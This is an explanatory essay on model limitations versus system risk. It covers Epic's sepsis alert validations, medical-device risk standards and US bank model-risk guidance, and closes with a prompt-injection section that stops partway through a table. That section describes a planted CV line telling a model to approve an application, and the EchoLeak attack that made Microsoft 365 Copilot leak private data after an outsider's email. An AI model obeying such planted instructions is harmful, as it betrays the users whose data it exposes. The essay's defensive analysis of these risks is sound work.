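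Epic Systems sells electronic health records, the software in which hospitals keep notes, test results and prescriptions. It released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. That version is a fixed-weight formula that combines about 50 items from a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders, as an Epic executive explains in Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. It produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score that reaches it triggers an alert. The formula is the model. The system also includes the threshold, the alert on the screen, the people who see it and what they are supposed to do next.

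### The Michigan validation

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, or 7%.

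The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model would reach 1, and random guessing 0.5. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients falsely flagged at each threshold, so the area does not depend on any one threshold. The team found an area of 0.63, while Epic's own documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

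A hospital also needs to know how the model performs at the alert threshold it uses, which was 6 at Michigan. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. The other numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

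Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert, was 83%.

Many of the 843 correct alerts gave staff no new information. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, which is 7% of all the sepsis cases and about one in 38 of all alerts. The researchers presented the 7% as evidence that the model added little to ordinary care. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic cited the same patients in its defence, saying that the model would probably have identified 183 people who might otherwise have been missed. Both readings are fair. Finding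 183 such patients in under a year would be a real benefit if staff were still paying attention after thousands of false alerts.

### One limitation, several failure modes

The limitation is weak discrimination, meaning that the model is poor at telling patients who will develop sepsis from those who will not. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues investigated why in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre. When they counted every score up to discharge, the area under the curve was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment.

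The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so it can score well by reflecting what doctors already suspect. The drop in its score is probably also due in part to having less information early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The score of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that it depended partly on doctors' suspicions.

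At least three failure modes can follow when a hospital uses the model. The simplest is the missed case, in which a patient is developing sepsis but the score stays below the threshold, so nobody receives an alert.

An alert can also come too late. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. In half of the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun. The model may not have been the only cause of the delay. The alert appeared only when a staff member opened the patient's chart, so even an accurate high score could go unseen until then.

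Staff may also ignore a correct alert. People who receive many false or redundant alerts start to pay less attention to all of them, which hospitals call alert fatigue. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) cites a second-hand figure that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as to the model. A more accurate model would help, but so would a higher threshold or a rule about who receives the alerts.

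The main risk is that treatment comes too late for a patient whom clinicians had not already identified. The 1,709 missed cases should therefore not all be counted as harms. In 85% of the sepsis cases that Kamran and colleagues studied, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Patients without sepsis are also at risk, because they may receive antibiotics they do not need or wait longer while staff respond to false alarms.

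### From a silent alarm to a harmed patient

Medical-device engineers call the step between a failure and a harm a hazardous situation. ISO 14971, the standard for how manufacturers should manage the risks of medical devices (ISO, 2019), defines hazard, harm and risk much as Guide 51 does, and places the hazardous situation between the hazard and the harm. It is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to one or more hazards, according to Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*. The standard's examples of hazards include incorrect information, which often confuses manufacturers because wrong information cannot injure anyone directly.

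For the sepsis alarm, the chain is as follows:

- **Hazard:** a low score for a patient who is developing sepsis.
- **Hazardous situation:** the patient has sepsis, no clinician has noticed, and no alert prompts anyone to look.
- **Harm:** organ damage or death that earlier treatment would have prevented.

A missed case becomes a hazardous situation only if the clinicians miss it too. Outsourced Pharma (2021) warns that analysts often confuse the probability of a failure mode with the probability of a hazardous situation, and so misjudge the risk. An analyst would make this mistake by treating the 67% of sepsis cases that the model missed at Michigan as the probability that a patient with sepsis goes untreated.

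*Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a discussion on a forum for regulatory professionals, describes how the standard's Annex C divides the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. Multiplying them gives the probability of harm.

Most of the figures in this example are invented. A hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 700 develop sepsis. Its clinicians recognise 80% of these cases in time without help, which leaves 140. The alarm flags one in five of those, the sensitivity Kamran and colleagues found for predictions made before treatment began, and staff act on every alert. The other 112 patients are in a hazardous situation, so P1 is 1.12%. If 5% of them die or suffer lasting damage because of the delay, P2 is 5%, and the expected number of patients harmed is 5.6. Without the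 alarm, it would be 7. If staff ignored half the alerts, it would be 6.3 with the same model.

This calculation assumes that clinicians stay as watchful as they were before the hospital installed the alarm. If they came to rely on it and recognised only 75% of cases on their own, the alarm would have no benefit, and below 75% the hospital would be better off without it. The model's accuracy alone cannot show whether clinicians are becoming less watchful.

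Dan O'Leary, a contributor to the forum discussion, thinks nobody should use P1 and P2 in practice. O'Leary calls the concept pedagogical and points out that Annex C is informative and creates no requirements. Few hospitals could supply reliable values for all the steps above, but separating the steps at least shows that a validation study provides only one of the numbers and that a hospital has to find the rest in its own records.

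### The fixed-model test

The fixed-model test changes how a model is used while keeping the model the same. Anything that stays the same is a limitation, and the rest belongs to the system or the risk. A hospital can most easily change the alert threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a revised version of Epic's model, run on 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing staff the scores. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of its alerts were correct. At a higher threshold, it caught 60% of cases, and 20% of its alerts were correct. Raising the threshold would give the hospital fewer false alarms but more missed cases, with the same model and patients.

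Positive predictive value also changes with prevalence, the share of patients who have sepsis. Suppose three hospitals each have 10,000 patients, and the model has the sensitivity (33%) and specificity (83%) found at Michigan. It would give true alerts for 33% of the patients with sepsis and false alerts for 17% of everyone else.

| Prevalence | Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
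|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 66 | 1,666 | 4% |
| 7% | 700 | 231 | 1,581 | 13% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 660 | 1,360 | 33% |

Someone who saw only the last column might think that the third hospital had bought a much better model.

In practice, several things tend to change together. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient, using a threshold of 6 throughout. Over about six weeks, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been as reliable as the earlier ones, but they still added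 to the burden on staff.

A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, changed the staff's response. From August to December 2019, the first version of the model ran in the emergency department for all patients in the trial, but staff saw the alerts for only some of them. When an alert was visible, a pharmacist was also notified. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the final analysis covered 285 patients with visible alerts and 313 with silenced ones. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with visible alerts and 3.0 hours with silenced ones, and that patients spent a median of 24.1 and 22.5 of the next 28 days, respectively, alive and out of hospital.

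So the version that performed poorly at Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. In the interview with Siwicki, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, attributed the result to "people, process and technology working in concert". Her explanation is plausible because the pharmacist was as much a part of the system as the score, though Epic, as the vendor, would welcome a favourable trial. The trial was small and took place at one hospital. It also ended early because the results were good, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate a benefit.

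Changing how staff receive alerts can also make a system worse. Many hospitals mute alerts for several hours after the first one to reduce alert fatigue, but an early false alarm could then silence a later alert that matters. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated muting with the revised model at three hospitals near Boston. The area under the curve, calculated on each score separately, fell from 0.62 to 0.53 when they muted alerts for eight hours.

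The area under the curve also varies somewhat between departments. When Dutta and colleagues tested how well each score predicted sepsis within eight hours at Mass General Brigham, the area was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Prevalence does not affect the area, but the mix of patients does. Nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill, so the patients who will develop sepsis stand out less. A limitation such as "weak discrimination" therefore needs to be recorded with the patient group in which it was measured, so that it can be checked, because it may be true in one ward and false in the next.

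### Epic's reply

Epic responded that the Michigan study had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should come before real use. The company said the study's low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, but attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Each health system has to balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user.

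The general point is sound, but it does not undermine the main finding. The area under the curve covers all thresholds, so changing the threshold could not have raised the 0.63. A higher threshold would also have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. The threshold was not an odd choice either, since Michigan's operations committee had chosen it for the hospital's own alerts and it was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, according to Kamran and colleagues.

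The dispute over the definition of sepsis is harder to settle. Epic developed the model using cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objects that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. His team used a definition closer to those federal agencies use. Singh still says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides were measuring different things.

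Later evidence supports this. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an area under the curve of 0.83 for the first version, the top of Epic's range. That study was at a different hospital, so the definition may not explain the whole difference. At Mass General Brigham, with the same model and patients, the area for the revised version ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three official definitions. Michigan's definition was still more useful for judging an early warning, because a model that learns when doctors act is of little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed anything.

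### The revised model

Epic released the revised version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted formula, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each done this further training. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the revised version did better than the first at every site. When it caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of its alerts were correct.

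Catching that 60% required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or flood its staff with alerts. These figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. The researchers left them out because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from that hour if a complete blood count is not yet available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

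The revised model depends less on what doctors already suspect. At Mass General Brigham, its accuracy hardly changed when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75, under the definition used in training, when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

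False alarms remain common. Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local training and found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, and 24 when they counted every score. The second figure is closer to what staff would experience if nobody muted the alerts.

Researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Not all of the studies concerned sepsis. The sepsis model's average area under the curve was 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a reasonable objection to applying the figure to the revised version, but by Epic's count, more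 than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Another 95, with 731 hospitals, were using the revised one.

There is much less evidence on whether patients do better. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the first version. Dutta and colleagues caution that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

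A more recent preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, compared mortality in 14,254 hospital encounters, after one health system had made the scores visible, with a statistical estimate of what it would have been otherwise. Mortality from all causes was 1.21%, a third lower than the expected 1.82%. Since only about a third of patients who die in hospital have sepsis, the alarm alone could have produced this difference only by preventing nearly all deaths among patients with sepsis. Other changes at the hospitals, or errors in the estimate, probably account for much of the difference. A randomised trial of the revised version, like the one at MetroHealth, would be more convincing.

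### Vendor, hospital and regulator

Epic is responsible for the model's design, including its inputs and its definition of sepsis. It says customers can see the full formula and accuracy figures for the first version. The Michigan researchers objected that such documents are confidential and not peer-reviewed, so outsiders cannot easily check them. According to Fierce Healthcare, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente argued in an accompanying editorial that developers will have to disclose more as their models become too complex for hospitals to validate.

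The hospital controls most of what changes in the fixed-model test: the threshold, who receives the alerts, how long they stay muted and what staff do about them. It can also switch the alerts off, as Michigan did within weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. In their study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues treat being able to do this quickly as a responsibility of any health system that uses AI in care. Under the owner test, a risk belongs to whoever can accept it or pay to reduce it, so the risk of delayed treatment belongs mainly to the hospital. That is a lot to ask of a small hospital with no data scientists, which may have little evidence beyond the vendor's figures.

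Public authorities already influence the alarm indirectly by judging hospitals on how they treat sepsis. Kamran and colleagues note that one federal quality measure encourages early treatment, making doctors more likely to act before the model raises an alert. Singh wants more direct oversight of clinical software. Mirugwe argues that regulators around the world treat accuracy measured before a product goes on sale as evidence of benefit, and that they should require tests on the kinds of patients it will be used on. Such a rule would probably have exposed the first version's weakness sooner. Hospitals would still need local checks, because each would choose its own threshold and decide who has to respond.

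## US bank guidance on model risk: use, exposure and ownership

Since 2011, US banks have had written guidance on who answers for errors in their models, a question that hospitals buying a sepsis alarm largely have to work out for themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by the Federal Reserve's number for it, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The new text distinguishes a model's weaknesses from the risk of using it more clearly than the old one did, but it is less clear about who owns that risk.

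### Errors and misuse in the 2011 guidance

In 2011, the agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Outputs can be incorrect because of a poor theory, bad data, a programming mistake or a shortcut taken to simplify the calculation. Misuse can occur even if the model is sound and its outputs are accurate. A bank may deliberately apply an existing model to a new product, or it may misuse one without noticing as markets and customers change. Checking the model for errors would not reveal either kind of misuse, just as testing Uber's software against its specification would not have revealed the danger in Tempe.

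In the agencies' view, decision-makers must understand a model's limitations to avoid misusing it. Some limitations are weaknesses, such as approximations. Others follow from assumptions that restrict a model to particular circumstances. For example, a model of mortgage losses might assume that house prices never fall by more than 10%. The assumption does no damage while prices rise, but a bank that forgets it may lend too much just before a larger fall.

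Bankers use the word "model" more broadly than most people in AI. In the 2011 definition, a model has a component that supplies data and assumptions, one that processes them, and one that turns the results into reports. This covers the trained component and part of the system around it. A bank would call a wrong number in an input sheet a model error, whereas an AI developer would probably say the model had worked correctly on bad data.

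### Inherent risk, exposure, purpose and use

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", which may result from decisions based on their output. Four things influence it:

- Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
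- Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions. A bank can measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
- Purpose is the nature and importance of the model's job. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier.
- Use is what people actually do with the model, which may go beyond its intended purpose.

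Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, and overall model risk is the model's inherent risk considered in the context of that materiality. The agencies give no formula or weights for combining these factors. They deal with use separately, warning that even a sound model carries high risk if a bank misapplies it.

Inherent risk is the closest of the four to a limitation, but they differ. Complexity makes errors more likely but is not itself something a model does badly, and input quality depends partly on the bank's own systems. Many risk managers use "inherent risk" to mean the risk before any safeguards, so the term needs a definition wherever it appears.

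Suppose a bank has a model that estimates how likely people are to default on a personal loan (the figures here are invented). Its training data included few people with short credit histories, and it predicts that 4% of this group will default when the true figure is 8%. The bank first uses the model to decide whom to invite by letter to apply, and loan officers assess every application without seeing the score. A year later, the bank lets the model approve loans by itself.

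| | Marketing | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation | Predicts 4% defaults among people with short credit histories, when 8% default | The same |
| Inherent risk | Little data on this group | The same |
| Exposure | 10,000 letters to this group, at $1 each | 2,000 loans to this group, at $10,000 each |
| Purpose | Choosing whom to invite | Deciding who gets credit |
| Materiality | Low | High |
| Likely cost of the limitation | At most $10,000 in wasted letters | About $480,000 in unexpected losses |

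The bank expects 80 of the 2,000 borrowers to default, but 160 do. If it loses $6,000 on each default, the 80 extra defaults cost $480,000. The fixed-model test applies here too, because the limitation stays the same while the risk becomes 48 times as large.

Under the 2026 guidance, the bank could reasonably call the marketing model immaterial. It might then only keep the model on a list, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that could make it material, such as letting it approve loans. The agencies advise a bank that extends a model's use to consider analysing the new use and its limitations, and to review its existing controls. A bank that reviewed models only after changes to the models themselves would miss the danger here, because only the use of this model changed.

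The agencies also want banks to assess model risk in aggregate, because several models may share data or assumptions. Suppose a second model, trained on the same records, estimates how much money the bank should set aside for bad loans. It would underestimate the same defaults, and the bank would have too little in reserve to cover them.

The word "financial" is new to the definition. The 2011 version covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. If the credit model instead overestimated the risk of lending to people with short credit histories, the bank would lose some interest, and people who could have repaid would be denied loans. NIST would count their loss as a harm, but it fits poorly into a definition whose examples are losses, misstated accounts and bad decisions at the bank. Anyone who uses this method to assess AI should still consider exposure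 and purpose, but measure exposure in people affected as well as money.

### Who may record, challenge and accept

The owner test identifies who has the authority to accept an item or pay to reduce it. The 2011 guidance is still useful here because the agencies separated the roles of ownership, controls and compliance.

Business units were generally responsible for the model risk from their strategies. Within a unit, the model owner was accountable for a model's use and performance. Risk-control staff measured the risk, set limits and managed independent validation, which checks that a model performs as expected for its intended use. They were also supposed to have the authority to restrict a model. Compliance meant having processes to ensure owners and control staff followed the bank's policies. The board of directors had ultimate responsibility and was supposed to keep the total risk within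 its tolerance.

| Action | Who may take it | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Record a limitation | Anyone who finds it, including developers, users, validators and vendors | A developer records the gap between 4% and 8% |
| Challenge the model or its use | People with no stake in the verdict, who neither built the model nor use it | A validator argues that the model should not approve these applicants by itself |
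| Restrict the use | Risk-control staff | They require a loan officer's approval until the bank settles the question |
| Accept the remaining risk | The business unit, within the board's tolerance | The head of lending accepts the expected loss or pays to reduce it |

The last row is an inference, because the agencies did not describe acceptance as a separate step. They have since done so in guidance on banks' dealings with outside companies, which they proposed in September 2026. "Residual risk acceptance" is one of the proposal's four components, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026).

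Accepting a risk for one use does not accept it for another. The head of marketing could accept $10,000 in wasted letters, but this would not authorise the lending department to lose $480,000. The head of lending could instead pay a loan officer $50 to review each of the 2,000 applications. If the reviews prevented half the extra losses, they would cost $100,000 and save $240,000. The developer who found the limitation knows the most about it but has no authority to decide whether to pay for the reviews or accept the losses.

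Challenge is the hardest of these actions to protect. The agencies wanted "effective challenge", which they said in 2011 depended on reviewers having the incentive to look for problems, the technical competence to find them and the influence to get them fixed. The agencies did not expect users to fill this role, because people seldom question a model whose errors benefit them.

### JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

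Events at JPMorgan Chase tested these ideas less than a year after the agencies published them. Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The portfolio's losses grew to nearly $6 billion in 2012, according to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator.

The bank measured the portfolio's risk partly by value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 20. The office changed its value-at-risk model in January 2012, and the bank had reversed the change by the time it filed its quarterly report in May, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn't require prior disclosure* (2013). The new model halved the measured risk overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*,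 an investment site's summary of the inquiry behind the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

An internal group that reviewed the model found that staff calculated value at risk on spreadsheets and that this process was "error prone". The bank's report, quoted by the consultant Henrico Dolfing (2024), describes "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another". A risk committee approved the model, but the bank never upgraded its computer systems to automate the work.

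In their 2011 guidance, the agencies had already warned that spreadsheets and other tools that users build for themselves are particularly prone to model risk. They also advised that if validation revealed significant deficiencies in a model, a bank should not use it, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the bank had resolved them.

The bank had therefore recorded the limitation, but the challenge had too little effect. Its task force found that some risk managers did not think they were independent enough to question the office's practices. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. The traders had little reason to complain about the model, because it made those positions look half as risky.

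JPMorgan could name the committee that approved the model, but that is not enough to pass the owner test. If the committee was accepting the spreadsheets as a temporary risk, someone also had to pay to replace them, and the bank did not. An owner has to know about the limitation, answer for the losses and control the money for the repair.

A more accurate value-at-risk model might not have prevented the loss, because people in the office were already dismissing other warnings. According to Insider Monkey, another risk measure indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". Other measurements reached about 270% of the permitted amount by February, and Ina Drew, the head of the office, agreed to raise the limit. In its internal review, described in the *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), JPMorgan Chase also blamed the office's poor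 judgement, execution and escalation of problems. The bank paid regulators $1.02 billion in penalties in autumn 2013, according to Henrico Dolfing, and the OCC's $300 million fine was partly for inadequate oversight and risk management.

### What the 2026 text removed

In their 2026 guidance, the agencies kept validation, monitoring and effective challenge but cut much of the detail about who is responsible for what. They dropped the term "model owner", the annual review of each model, and the explicit duties of the board, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). They also put less weight on separating validators from developers, and the guidance now ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to how the bank organises its staff.

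The new guidance keeps some of the old division of roles in general terms. The agencies still recommend clear accountability and naming the people responsible for key activities, and they want challengers to have enough independence and influence to change a model. A bank can therefore pass the owner test, but it has to decide for itself which role accepts the risk.

The agencies also stated that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning the findings that examiners issue to a bank. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) limits this to non-compliance "alone". That is consistent with a footnote in the guidance, which allows the agencies to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who found spreadsheets like JPMorgan's today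 would probably have to show that they made the bank unsafe, rather than just cite the guidance.

The new text also covers less. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from a previous threshold of $1 billion. The agencies no longer count simple arithmetic, such as basic spreadsheet calculations, as a model. JPMorgan's model would probably still count, because value at risk is a statistical estimate even when a bank calculates it in a spreadsheet. But the agencies have removed the detailed advice on checking computer code and on comparing value-at-risk forecasts with actual losses.

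In its covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve attributes the changes to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The agencies want each bank to match its practices to its size, complexity and risks. According to Orrick, the industry and the OCC say the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially for community banks.

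The JPMorgan case partly supports both sides. The bank had a review group, a risk committee and a chief risk officer, so formal roles do not guarantee a rigorous review. However, some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to object, a problem that separate reporting lines are meant to solve. An examiner can also check an organisation chart more easily than the rigour of a review. The agencies were right not to treat structure as proof of good validation, but for large banks they could have kept the advice on independence.

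The limits on supervisory criticism have also drawn political opposition. In October 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that she argued the policies would leave banks more vulnerable to cyber threats. Her complaint concerned examiners' powers in general rather than the model risk guidance in particular.

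### Generative and agentic AI

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies say both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would cover the credit model in the example even if it used machine learning, but not a bank's version of the furniture shop's assistant. For generative and agentic tools, the agencies direct banks to their general risk management and governance.

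In April, the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request would let banks and others comment before the agencies decided whether to act. It was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has published a separate request, described by FedScoop, about examinations of banks' information technology.

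Critics object that the exclusion leaves banks without help where they most need it. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical because AI is progressing so fast, but argues that banks still have to face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more optimistic and thinks examiners already have some suitable tools. By June, examiners were asking banks about human oversight, vendors and "kill switches" for AI systems, according to CNA's sources.

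On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. It says a bank may classify a system's risk by the consequences of failure, the power to act that the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. This approach extends the reasoning behind materiality to systems that act.

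The same reasoning applies to credit. The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in its highest tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting one tier lower, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The lower tier makes sense only if the person using the AI can overrule it in practice. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC wants reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject an output or stop the system. JPMorgan's reviewers had enough information to see the problem but lacked the influence to get it fixed.

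The OCC has also brought back a form of ownership. Its framework suggests that boards and senior managers identify accountable executives and "use-case owners", according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A use-case owner suits a general-purpose model better than a model owner does, because the same model may draft marketing letters in one department and assess loans in another, with different risks. However, the framework creates no enforceable requirements, so a bank does not break a rule merely by failing to name such an owner.

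## Prompt injection: designing around a limitation that training has not removed

The AI agents that the US bank guidance excludes have a weakness that no bank can remove by itself. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to search a mailbox or send a message. The model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction. Planting such a sentence to misdirect the model is called prompt injection.

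In the December 2025 blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant's CV contains a line telling the model to approve it. The model may follow this instruction, even though the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system. This is indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, users type the instruction themselves.

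### The limitation, the failure mode and the risk

The limitation is that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. This becomes dangerous in a system that has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta". The failure mode is that such a system reads a planted instruction and sends the private data to whoever planted it.

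Suppose the furniture shop lets its assistant read incoming email, look up any order and write replies, so that the assistant now has all three. The shop holds the details of 20,000 customers and estimates that a leak would cost it £200,000. It expects 20 emails a year with planted instructions and thinks one in a thousand would succeed, so the chance of a leak is about 2% a year. (All the figures are invented.) The head of customer service owns this risk because she answers for the assistant and can withdraw its access. The publisher's proofreading tool runs on the same model and has the same limitation, but it has no mailbox or customer records, so a planted sentence in a manuscript could at worst spoil the proofreading.

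Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of AI security problems, lists prompt injection as a risk and records who can reduce each one. For prompt injection, it names both the companies that train models and those that build products on them. For "rogue actions", meaning unintended actions by an agent, it names only the product builders, because they decide which tools the agent gets. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* goes further, stating that most real-world failures of high-risk AI systems begin in the software that connects the parts, not in the model. RAND gives no figures, but one well-documented flaw fits this description.

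### EchoLeak and its severity score

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that draws on a user's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot disclose private data by emailing the user, who did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which the researchers called EchoLeak, in May and disclosed it in June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

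The attack combined prompt injection with several weaknesses in the product. An entry in a database of software flaws, Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), attributes it to poor isolation between trusted and untrusted parts of Copilot. It also gives the flaw's severity score, 9.3 out of 10, which counts as "critical". The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide what to fix first. It combines eight ratings:

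| Property | EchoLeak's rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can be anywhere |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker needs no account |
| User interaction | None | The victim does not have to do anything |
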